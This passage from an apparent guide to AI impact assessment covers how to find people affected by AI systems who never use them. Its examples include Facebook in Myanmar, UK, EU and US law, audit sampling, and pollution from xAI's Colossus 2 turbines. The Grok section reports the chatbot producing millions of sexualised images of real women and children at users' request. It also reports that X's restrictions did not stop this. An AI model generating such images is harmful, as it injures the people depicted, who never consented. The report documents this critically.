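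In *ECHO*, the scenario method that Tantalaki and colleagues tried on a hiring tool, the researchers instead write the scenarios and other people judge the harm. This makes the answers easy to compare, but the team has already fixed the list of stakeholders before anyone outside it sees the list. *ECHO* is therefore better for examining how a known group might suffer than for finding a new one. Ending the survey with an open question about who is missing from the scenarios would make it more useful for finding new groups.

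### The order of the search and when to stop

It makes sense to start with the incident records, because they are free and describe harm that has happened. An afternoon is probably enough to search them for one type of use. The assessors can then use the language model to fill in some of the slow harms that don't make the news, and running it after the incident search lets them see what it adds. Complaint files and frontline staff come next. Patients, carers and others outside the hospital come last, because their time is the most valuable and the assessors will have better questions to ask by then.

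Assessors shouldn't show anyone the list at the start of an interview. People who see a list of twenty groups tend to comment on those twenty. Asking an open question first and then showing the list lets assessors find groups they missed and check the ones they already have.

After each source, the assessors write down which groups it added, and they stop when a new source adds no new group. To apply this rule honestly, they need to define both terms beforehand. A *new group* is one that the tool affects in a way not yet on the list. Patients with a speech impairment are a new group because the tool may misunderstand them, but left-handed patients are not. A *new source* must differ in kind from those already used, so ten more runs of the same model don't count, and neither does a fifth doctor from the same clinic.

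Even then, the sign can appear too early. Incident databases and language models both depend on published text, so a model may add nothing to a database's list because both miss the same people. The hospital should therefore not stop before it has asked at least some people who will never operate the tool and tried at least one source for each of the five paths. Nurses will not mention the data centre, however many the hospital asks.

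A rough calculation, which biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches, can show how many groups are probably still missing. Suppose that the language model names 18 groups and the interviews produce 15, with 12 groups on both lists. The interviews found 12 of the model's 18 groups, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the groups, the total is 15 divided by two-thirds, which is between 22 and 23. The two lists contain 21 different groups, so one or two are probably missing. The calculation assumes that the sources are independent and that every group is equally easy to find. Neither is true here, and both searches tend to miss the groups that are hard to find, so the real number missing is likely to be higher. If the two lists hardly overlap, many groups are probably still missing.

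Many assessors will run out of time before new sources stop adding groups to the list. One of the most active contributors to the AI Incident Database described to Richards and colleagues stopping the search for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. Assessors should state which happened, because readers will trust the list less if the last source was still adding new groups.

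## People harmed through platforms they do not use

A social media company's list of account holders is a poor guide to whom its platform affects, because the platform can harm people through content they never see. Users can share a fake nude of a colleague who has no account, call for attacks on a minority whose members mostly use other services, or post a false claim that leads an angry crowd to the wrong house.

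Scammers harm the people they impersonate. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated or altered material to suggest that a public figure had profited from an investment. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the victims as users who risk losing money. It does not count the people the scammers impersonated, some of whom may never have used Facebook.

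A platform's account list can be misleading about the people on it. If a stranger uses an AI tool on X to undress a woman in a photo, and she has an X account, the company's records show her as a user. But she did not operate the tool, so in that deployment she is a third party, just as she would be without an account.

### Facebook in Myanmar

From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators reported a year later that people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Facebook had about 20 million users in a country of more than 50 million, so most people had no account. A Rohingya villager without a phone could be endangered by posts her neighbours read.

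Facebook commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar. BSR followed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which start from the people whose rights are at risk, whether or not they are customers. It interviewed about 60 people on two visits. Its report, published in November 2018, found that Facebook had become a means of spreading hatred and causing harm, although nobody fully understood the link between posts and violence offline. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough.

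A survey of Facebook's users in Myanmar would have reached many people who read hateful posts but few of the people those posts were about. User reports have a similar weakness, because they depend on somebody seeing a post and objecting to it, and people who share a post's hostility have little reason to report it. By Facebook's own figures, it found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017 before anyone reported it. That share had risen to 63% by the third quarter of 2018.

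BSR's assessment is a better guide to whom to consult than to when to consult them, because it came more than a year after the expulsions began and long after Facebook had become the main way people in Myanmar used the internet.

### The UK's "affected person"

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* gives the legal status of "affected person" to anyone in the United Kingdom who does not use the service in question and fits at least one of four descriptions.

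| Limb | Who it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The subject of the content | A teacher whose pupils post a fake nude of her |
| (b) | A member of a group with a certain characteristic that the content targets | A Muslim shopkeeper in a town where posts call for attacks on Muslims |
| (c) | A parent of, or another adult responsible for, a child who uses the service or is the subject of the content | A father whose daughter appears in an altered school photo |
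| (d) | An adult who helps another adult to use the service, if that adult needs the help and is a user or the subject of the content | A carer who reads posts aloud to a blind man |

Services must let affected persons easily report content they consider illegal. If children are likely to use the service, affected persons can also report content harmful to children. They can complain that a provider has left illegal content up, or is failing in its duties to deal with such content and make reporting easy. The provider must take appropriate action, and the complaints procedure must be easy to use. Search engines must accept reports from the same four groups, so the teacher can report a search result as well as the original post.

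The Act does not require anyone to consult the teacher before a new feature launches or to tell her that the image exists, and she may be the last person in the school to find out.

The definition also has gaps. If a post gives a judge's home address and urges people to burn the house down, the judge is the subject of the post, but her husband, who lives there too, is not clearly covered by any of the four categories. A woman in France whose photo circulates among British users is excluded because she is not in the UK.

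The duty to assess risks does not use the term "affected person", so a provider can comply without working through the four limbs. A provider's assessment of illegal content must cover "the user base" and the risk that users will encounter such content. Later items refer to harm to "individuals", which includes the teacher. Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces the Act, describes its job on its website as making online services safer "for the people who use them". Assessors would still do well to use the limbs as headings, and to add a fifth for people endangered by content that is not about them.

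### Risk assessments and audits in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34 they must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that come from their design, their related systems or the way people use them. They must also do so before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four groups of risk:

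- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as dignity and privacy
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lists four groups of risk, none of them limited to a platform's users. A fake nude of a woman without an account could fit three of the four. But a platform can describe that risk without saying who it affects, because Article 34 requires only kinds of risk to be identified, whereas Article 27 of the AI Act requires the categories of people affected. The DSA's preamble encourages platforms to involve representatives of groups their services could affect, but only "where appropriate".

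Article 37 of the DSA requires the platform to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor could conclude that a risk assessment was not diligent because it ignored the people shown in images. But Article 37 does not require auditors to draw up their own list of affected people, so if the platform and the auditor both think mainly of users, the audit will not correct the omission.

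The DSA gives broader reporting rights than the UK Act. Anyone can notify a platform of illegal content without having to fit one of four descriptions, and if the platform rejects the notice, they can challenge the decision through its internal complaints system. The judge's husband could therefore report the post in the EU without showing that it was about him.

### The American right to removal

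The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives people shown in intimate images a stronger but narrower right. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host user-generated content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. The request must state that the person did not consent to publication, but the person does not need an account on the platform. The Act covers AI-generated fakes as well as real photographs. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty.

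The definition of an intimate image depends mainly on nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini usually falls outside it. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about, but if an image tool can produce a slightly different version in seconds, the person depicted may have to find and report each one. The Act also has no equivalent of the UK's second limb, which makes sense for intimate images because the injury is to a particular person.

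### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which in January 2026 also owned X. Anyone reading a thread on X could call on Grok in a reply, and it would answer in public. In December 2025, xAI introduced a feature that let Grok edit images. Previously, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a person making a sexualised fake had to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the image in private, and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single reply could do all of this.

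On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. According to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users had asked it to remove the clothes of women and children in real photos.

#### Whom the images showed

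Some of the women were well-known influencers, musicians or actresses, but others seemed to be ordinary users of X. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people presented as women. Public figures appeared in only 6% of all the images. Some of the other 94% may have shown imaginary people or no people at all, but a list of celebrities would still have missed most of the people at risk.

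Lawsuits in the US allege harm to people beyond Grok's current users. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a woman in Wisconsin who alleges that somebody used Grok to make explicit images from a photo of her middle school graduation, when she was 14. A group in Tennessee is suing over images based on school photos. In California, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of that abuse, which would have connected her to the system before anyone typed a request. xAI denies responsibility and says that users generated the images.

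#### How many there were

The two best-known estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced are 1.8 million and 3 million. For the first, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images were probably sexualised images of women.

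The second estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit which randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures. The researchers classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images. They included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which partly explains why their estimate is higher.

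Each sampled image stands for about 230 others. With a sample this large, sampling error could shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way, so the definition of "sexualised" affects it much more. The estimate for children is less certain. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which gives a total of about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

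Neither estimate is a count of victims, because one woman may appear in dozens of images and an image of two people may have two victims. The Center also did not examine the original photos or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. So some of the images may show adults who asked for them, or people who do not exist.

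X limited image generation on Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, and a week later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues collected their data after both announcements, between 19 February and 27 March. They confirmed that in 1,526 (3.05%) of 50,041 public conversations where Grok had made an image, a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and got one. Excluding the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%.

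The earlier figure of 65% counts images that look sexual, while the later figure of 3% counts conversations in which somebody explicitly asked for a sexualised image, so the two do not show that the problem shrank. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and do not claim to know whether the rate fell, but they do show that the restrictions failed to stop the practice. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

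#### What X had assessed

Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the DSA mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Based on how the two services are connected, she argues that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", so X should have included it. The Commission has not yet ruled on this.

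Vergnolle also found that the reports treat protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling which children can use the platform. This clearly shows the mistake of counting only account holders as affected. An age check can protect a 12-year-old who tries to log in, but it can't stop an adult from uploading a child's school photo. One of the reports called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X's controls were managing it.

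Other reviews of DSA reports have mostly focused on other questions. In 2025 a coalition of civil society groups criticised the first round of reports for showing little sign of meaningful consultation with affected communities. The Commission's recent findings concern users. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes the Commission's preliminary view that TikTok failed to assess how repeated recommendations could expose users to harmful series of videos about sadness or body image. That harm falls on viewers, so the focus on users is reasonable, as it partly is in the Meta case. But nobody seems to have counted how often the reports of all the large platforms identify people without accounts. A reviewer could do this fairly easily, because the platforms have to publish the reports.

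#### What regulators have done

The quickest responses came from Asia. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and India sent X a formal notice, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation.

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, partly to determine whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation two weeks later. It is similarly examining whether X carried out a special assessment of Grok's features before launching them and sent it to the Commission, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

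By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the rest of the investigation will focus on illegal content and X's systems for reports and complaints. That focus suits non-users, since reporting and complaining are the two rights the UK Act gives them. If Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its duties, Ofcom will next issue a provisional notice, and X can respond. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

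Regulators have more power over images on X than over those made elsewhere with Grok, although the woman pictured suffers much the same harm either way. X's January restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone service for producing illegal images, because the UK's Online Safety Act did not cover the way it made them.

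Clubic also reports that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. Harm to people without accounts had become a financial risk for investors, but only after the images had spread.

### Whom a platform audit samples

Auditors measuring harm on a platform have to decide what to sample before they start. They can sample accounts, posts, views or people harmed, and the choice can change the result. If one fake image gets a million views and a thousand others get ten each, the thousand make up almost all of a sample of posts, but the single image makes up about 99% of a sample of views. If all thousand show the same woman, a sample of people harmed would count her once.

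Fontana and colleagues defined their population as public conversations with Grok in which it produced an image. They created ten test accounts that visited the page listing Grok's replies at random times, and each visit returned about twenty of the latest conversations. This gives a reasonable picture of Grok's public activity. But because each visit returned about the same number however busy Grok was, conversations from quiet hours were probably more likely to enter the sample than those from busy ones. The researchers also lost 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available. Some of those may have been among the worst, if X or the users had removed them for that reason.

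Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7% of the people targeted as private individuals. This figure is uncertain because the AI model that assigned the roles was right only 52% of the time when humans checked it. The researchers consider the share conservative, since some people in other categories may also be private individuals. But the model may also have mistaken some little-known performers for private individuals, which would inflate the share.

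| Method | What it measures well | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of users | What account holders see, and how it affects them | People without accounts; people who left because of abuse; anyone who does not know about an image |
| Sample of content | How common a type of public post is | Private chats and deleted posts; what happened to the person shown; often, who that person is |
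| Test accounts | What the platform shows or allows in a given situation | Harm outside the platform; experiences that depend on a real person's history and contacts |

All three methods share the weakness of starting from the platform. To reach people who do not use it, an auditor could survey the general population, but even a large survey finds few victims of a rare harm. If one adult in a thousand has appeared in a sexualised fake, a survey of 2,000 adults would include about two of them, and they might not know about it. Schools, lawyers and victim helplines can lead an auditor to more cases. These cases cannot show how common the harm is, because people who ask for help are not typical of everyone affected, but they can show what kinds of people a content sample has missed.

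Outside auditors also depend on the platform for data. The DSA entitles qualified researchers to request public data to study systemic risks. Fontana and colleagues requested data from X in late 2025. X refused, so they used test accounts, which probably broke its rules. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes a similar refusal to AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that wanted to detect accounts promoting "nudify" apps. X replied that the group had not shown a connection to systemic risks, using the same words as in many other rejections. At the end of 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data.

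An auditor can test the reporting system without any such data. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on X, in which researchers reported some images as non-consensual nudity and others as breaches of copyright. X removed the copyright images quickly, but three weeks later it had not removed any of those reported as nudity. If the person sending the reports had no account, the same test could show whether non-users can exercise their rights.

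## Neighbours of data centres and power plants

The AI model behind the hospital's note-writing tool runs in a data centre, a building full of computers. A family living beside it may hear the cooling fans or breathe exhaust from a power plant next door, but only their address connects them to the tool. By contrast, when a platform harms someone without an account, a post or an image usually connects the two. To list people like this family, assessors have to draw an area on a map, and who is listed depends on how they draw it.

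### Three ways to draw the area

Researchers in environmental justice study whether pollution falls more heavily on poor people and ethnic minorities. Their simplest method is the *host-unit count*, which includes everyone in the census unit that contains the site. In the US the unit is often a census tract, which averages about 4,000 residents.

A *distance count* includes everyone within a set distance of the site. The circle usually cuts through several census units, so researchers count each unit's residents in proportion to how much of its area lies inside the circle. If the circle covers a quarter of a census tract with 4,000 residents, they add 1,000. This technique, *areal apportionment*, assumes that residents are spread evenly across each unit.

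A *dispersion model* estimates where pollution travels, using data such as the amount released, chimney height and wind direction. Assessors choose a level of added pollution and count everyone who lives where the model predicts more than that.

Suppose an AI company builds a gas power plant for its data centre near the eastern edge of Tract A, which is mostly farmland. Tract A covers 20 square miles and has 2,000 residents, 10% of them from ethnic minorities. A one-mile circle around the plant covers a tenth of Tract A and half of Tract B, a small, crowded district with 6,000 residents, 60% of them from minorities. The wind usually blows from the west and carries the exhaust over the nearest homes to the far side of Tract B and on to Tract C, a suburb five miles away with 9,000 residents, 30% of them from minorities.

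| Method | Who counts | People | Share from minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-unit count | All of Tract A | 2,000 | 10% |
| Distance count, one mile | A tenth of Tract A and half of Tract B | 3,200 | 57% |
| Dispersion model | A third of Tract B and all of Tract C | 11,000 | 35% |

The company could truthfully report any of these rows. If it chose the host-unit count, it would describe the neighbours as few and mostly white, although 1,800 of the 2,000 live more than a mile from the plant.

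The distance count suits noise, which fades with distance, while the dispersion model suits exhaust. The 200 people in the nearest part of Tract A belong on the list because of noise, even though they fall outside the dispersion model's area. It therefore makes sense to draw a separate area for each effect and then combine the lists.

Both better methods still depend on choices and assumptions. If everyone in Tract B lives in the half nearer the plant, the circle contains 6,200 people, not 3,200. With a lower pollution threshold, the model might include several more suburbs. The assessment should state the radius and the threshold, and show how the totals change with them.

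### Race near hazardous waste sites

The choice of method has changed the answer to a politically important question. In the 1990s, several national studies found little or no difference in racial make-up between American neighbourhoods with hazardous waste facilities and those without. *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste* (Mohai and Saha, 2007) compared the methods on the 608 facilities from one of those studies, using the 1990 census and counting white Hispanics as non-white.

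| Method | Non-white share near a facility | Non-white share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Host tracts | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| Tracts with at least half their area within one mile | 46.2% | 24.0% |
| One-mile circles, with partial tracts apportioned by area | 43.2% | 24.0% |

A gap of about one percentage point became one of about 20, partly because many of the facilities were close to a tract boundary. Nearly half (49%) were within a quarter of a mile of the edge of their tract, and 71% were within half a mile. A host-unit count puts people just across that edge in the comparison group, along with people hundreds of miles away.

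The other reason is the size of the tracts. The smallest host tract covered less than a tenth of a square mile and the largest more than 7,500 square miles. In a tract that large, most residents may never go near the facility.

The method also affected the apparent causes. After accounting for income, education and jobs, Mohai and Saha found that the share of Black or Hispanic residents helped to predict where facilities were when they used distance, but not when they used host tracts. They suggest that deliberate targeting or housing discrimination may be partly responsible, though a comparison at a single date cannot show which.

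*Which came first, people or pollution* (Mohai and Saha, 2015) reviewed studies that followed neighbourhoods over time to test two explanations for who lives near polluting facilities. Companies may choose places where minorities already live, or richer residents may move away after a facility opens and poorer people move in. The evidence is mixed for both explanations and generally weaker for the second. An assessor does not need to settle this before listing the neighbours, because current residents hear the noise and breathe the air either way. But the assessor should recount them every few years in case the population has changed.

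These figures are more than 30 years old and concern waste facilities, so they don't show who lives near data centres. Mohai and Saha acknowledge that distance is also only a rough guide to exposure. They still defend using it, partly because the data for dispersion models are often incomplete, and partly because neighbours also suffer from smells, traffic and falling house prices, which do not depend only on the wind.

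### xAI's gas turbines

xAI, the maker of Grok, is now part of SpaceX and has built large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Chow (2025), in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, reported data linking a Memphis data centre to surges of pollution in a historically Black part of the city. The larger dispute now concerns a newer data centre, Colossus 2.

Colossus 2 is in the Whitehaven neighbourhood of Memphis, just north of the state line, but its main power site is in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the grid could not supply enough power in time, so the company brought in portable gas turbines. Mississippi's regulator had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit.

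#### Who lives nearby

Some of the nearest residents live in Colonial Hills, a mixed-income part of Southaven. One of them, Taylor Logsdon, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake, despite a $7 million sound wall. Other residents blame the noise for migraines and ringing ears, according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*, and the mayor's advice was to "consider selling". Logsdon does not think her family could afford to move. If neighbours who can afford to move do so, Southaven will have the kind of population change that Mohai and Saha describe.

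Across the state line from the site, about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles are Black, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. This figure covers only the Tennessee part of the circle, so it does not give the racial make-up of everyone within five miles. A count of Southaven alone would leave out everyone in Memphis. Mississippi's regulators decided whether the turbines needed permits, although some of the people closest to the turbines live in Tennessee.

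#### What anyone has measured

The number of turbines is hard to establish. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. In July Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) put the number at 59, based on messages between regulators and the company. Gaffney reports that state regulators counted 69 by July, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

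The estimates of pollution differ too. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) cites the NAACP's estimate, from its complaint, that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Nitrogen oxides are a main cause of smog. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an alleged figure of more than 5,000 tons. The site's growth from 27 turbines to 69 could explain most of the difference. Scaling 1,700 tons by the number of turbines gives about 4,300 tons, and scaling it by capacity gives about 6,100.

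Both figures are allegations about what the plant emits or could emit, and neither shows how much reaches a particular street. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026), published in February, includes thermal images from a drone. Such images can show that turbines are hot and therefore running, but not how much they emit. Air monitors measure what people breathe, but they pick up pollution from every source at once, and their results can be disputed. In June, the county health department questioned the integrity of data from community air monitoring in South Memphis, according to *Shelby Co. Health Department Questions Integrity of Community Air Monitoring Report Data* (Stephenson, 2026). The researchers replied that their report was valuable evidence of residents' chronic exposure.

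Noise is easier to attribute because neighbours can hear where it comes from. In August, *Noise pollution from data centers is coming* (Eggers, 2026) reported that noise might be reaching dangerous levels near the state line.

#### What the parties dispute

Much of the legal argument is about permits. In July 2025, Mississippi's regulator told xAI that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. xAI argued that it had relied on this view. In June 2026, the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused on 19 October. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources".

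The case can therefore continue, and a later section explains when neighbours can sue. But the ruling does not establish who breathes the exhaust or how much. An assessor would still need to count the people living within a set distance of the noise and model how the exhaust disperses, in both states.

### Health costs far from the data centre

Most data centres buy electricity from the grid, so much of their pollution comes from power plants elsewhere. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024; originally titled *The Unpaid Toll*) estimated the damage this pollution does to health across the US mainland. The estimate covers all data centres, including those that mostly run software other than AI.

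Han and colleagues worked out what share of the electricity in each of 14 grid regions went to data centres. If the share in one region was 5%, they attributed 5% of the pollution from every power plant in that region to data centres. They then entered these emissions into COBRA, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). COBRA estimates how pollution spreads to each county, how many illnesses and early deaths result, and what these cost in dollars. They also included diesel backup generators, assuming that these emit 10% of what their permits allow.

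The estimated total cost for 2023 was $6.7 billion (range $5.0 to $8.3 billion), with about 430 early deaths. Power plants accounted for 92% of the cost. The estimate for 2028 is between $11.7 and $20.9 billion, depending on how fast data centres grow.

The national average cost for 2023 was about $47 per household, but the cost in the worst-affected county was about seven times higher. Several counties in West Virginia are among the most affected, partly because coal plants there supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. Even exhaust from backup generators travels, so Loudoun County, which has the most data centres in Virginia, ranks only tenth for the cost per household of the state's generators, behind three counties in Maryland. Counting only people within a set distance of Loudoun's data centres would miss all of these other places.

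#### How far to trust the estimates

Han and colleagues describe their results as a first approximation and say that nobody should use the figures to support or oppose a specific project. COBRA's baseline emissions reflect regulations as of May 2018, so the estimates will be too high wherever power plants have become cleaner than expected since then. The deaths are also model estimates, and nobody can trace one to a particular data centre.

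Benzinga reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta argued that a study of their data centres' health costs had overestimated their pollution. One source of disagreement is how to treat clean energy that a company buys elsewhere. Han and colleagues ignore such purchases, which is reasonable for a study of local air. A wind farm in Texas doesn't reduce the pollution breathed by someone living downwind of a coal plant in West Virginia.

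The most detailed criticism concerns a different study that also used COBRA. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, commissioned it to examine a data centre in Loudoun County that runs on its own gas turbines. Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026), from the state's environmental regulator, objects that the study assumed the highest emissions the permit allows. In 2025 the site emitted 69% of its limit for fine particles and 47% of its limit for nitrogen oxides. COBRA's results are roughly proportional to emissions, so using the 2025 figures would reduce the estimated harm from directly emitted fine particles by about a third.

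The regulator also criticises the model the study used to work out where the pollution goes. In another case, that model predicted at least five times as much fine-particle pollution as the regulator's preferred method. A difference that large in Loudoun County would matter much more than the first objection, but the comparison covers only one location.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as harm. The regulator considers health effects unlikely because the air meets federal standards. The Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) replied that the regulator had assessed compliance rather than health, which was the subject of the council's study. Han and colleagues point out that the EPA treats fine particles as harmful even below the legal limit. On that view, a plant can obey its permit and still affect its neighbours. Wittenberg (2026), in *Emails Show Virginia Regulators Downplayed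 Data Center Health Concerns*, reports that the regulator's staff rushed to find faults in the study. That is a reason to check their objections carefully, but the emissions figures could still be right.

The objection about permitted emissions does not apply to Han and colleagues, who assumed that generators emit only 10% of what their permits allow. They accept that their simplified model cannot assign blame. Their method is useful for deciding which distant counties to examine, but it gives results only for whole counties, so it cannot single out the streets nearest a site. It would also misplace the harm from Colossus 2, because it spreads a data centre's electricity use over the region's power plants, while much of the exhaust from Colossus 2 comes from turbines in Southaven.

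### Water and electricity customers

Some data centres use a lot of water for cooling. This affects people who share the supply, such as the water company's other customers or farmers who pump from the same aquifer. A data centre can also affect electricity bills throughout the territory its power company serves. If the company builds new lines for the data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers' bills, a household 80 miles away may pay more.

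Laws can change who counts as affected by a data centre. According to the Network for Public Health Law, New Jersey passed an act in July that makes data centre companies pay for their own energy use and the grid infrastructure it requires. If the act works as intended, there will be less reason to include the state's other energy customers in an assessment.

### What one deployment can answer for

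Few deployments have a data centre to themselves, so one solution is to divide the centre's effects among its customers by share of computing use. If a data centre causes $10 million of damage to health a year and the hospital's tool uses a hundred-thousandth of its computing, the tool's share is $100 a year. The hospital might reasonably decide that this is too little to examine. But if 100,000 similar customers decide the same, nobody examines any of the $10 million.

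Another approach is to look at the *marginal load*, the difference the extra demand makes. In a region that gets half its electricity from nuclear power and half from gas, the nuclear plant probably runs at full power anyway, so the extra electricity comes from gas. The tool then causes about twice as much pollution as a simple share would attribute to it, since that method assigns half of the tool's electricity to each source. The result also depends on the size of the contract. One more hospital may change almost nothing. If a customer is large enough to make the operator install another turbine, that customer is responsible for the turbine's exhaust.

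Location affects the answer under either approach. Han and colleagues estimate that training a model about as large as Meta's Llama 3.1 takes 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The health cost would be about $0.23 million at a data centre in Oregon and $2.5 million at one in Iowa. They also calculated that one technology company could cut its health costs by about 26% by moving work between its American data centres, if each could take up to one and a half times its usual load. Moving work only to reduce carbon emissions would raise health costs by almost 3%. The hospital therefore cannot learn much about the effects on people living near the power plants from a provider's promise of low-carbon computing.

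The last option is to attribute no effects to the deployment. This is sensible for effects that have already happened, such as the pollution from training a model before the hospital bought the tool. But if the hospital doesn't know where the data centre is, it should instead list the neighbours and mark the effect as unknown.

Marginal load is more useful when a deployer is choosing between tools or deciding whether to use one at all, because it shows what the choice would change. Shares are better for dividing a bill. Neither is a good way to decide whether neighbours count as affected, since almost any single customer looks harmless by either measure. It is more practical for the data centre's operator to assess the whole site once, and for each deployer to refer to that assessment and state its own share. When one company uses a site mainly for its own model, that model accounts for most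 of the load. xAI trains Grok at Colossus 2, so an assessment of Grok should include the turbines' neighbours.

### What US environmental review still requires

Assessors are now less likely to find the neighbours identified in official documents. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, including many of the projects they fund or approve. The Act usually doesn't cover a private data centre on private land with a state air permit.

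The Supreme Court narrowed what these studies must cover in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not fully examining the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court held instead that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable decisions about how far a study should extend.

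The Court also said that a project's own effects may count even when they occur far away, and gave the example of emissions that drift downwind. An agency reviewing a data centre would therefore still have reason to study the exhaust from the site's own generators, even where it drifts into the next state. But the agency could probably leave out a separate power plant that supplies the data centre through the grid. Han and colleagues estimate that such plants cause more than 90% of the damage to health.

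Agencies also have less reason to consider neighbours' race and income. A 1994 executive order told them to identify and address disproportionate effects on minorities and people with low incomes, and President Biden added to it with a second order in 2023. President Trump revoked both in January 2025. Agencies must still consider significant effects on people within the scope of a review.

In February 2025 the EPA took down EJScreen, an online map that let anyone draw a circle around a site and see the residents' race, income and exposure to pollution. Outside groups have published copies, but these will become outdated unless somebody updates them. The census figures are still public, so an assessor with ordinary mapping software can count the residents within a given distance of a site without EJScreen.

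The main official check on a site like Southaven before it operates is the air permit. Reviewers mostly consider whether pollution will stay within legal limits, though the public usually gets a chance to comment. Mississippi treated the turbines as exempt, so the company could start them without first getting a permit.

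## Third parties and downstream agents when an AI agent acts

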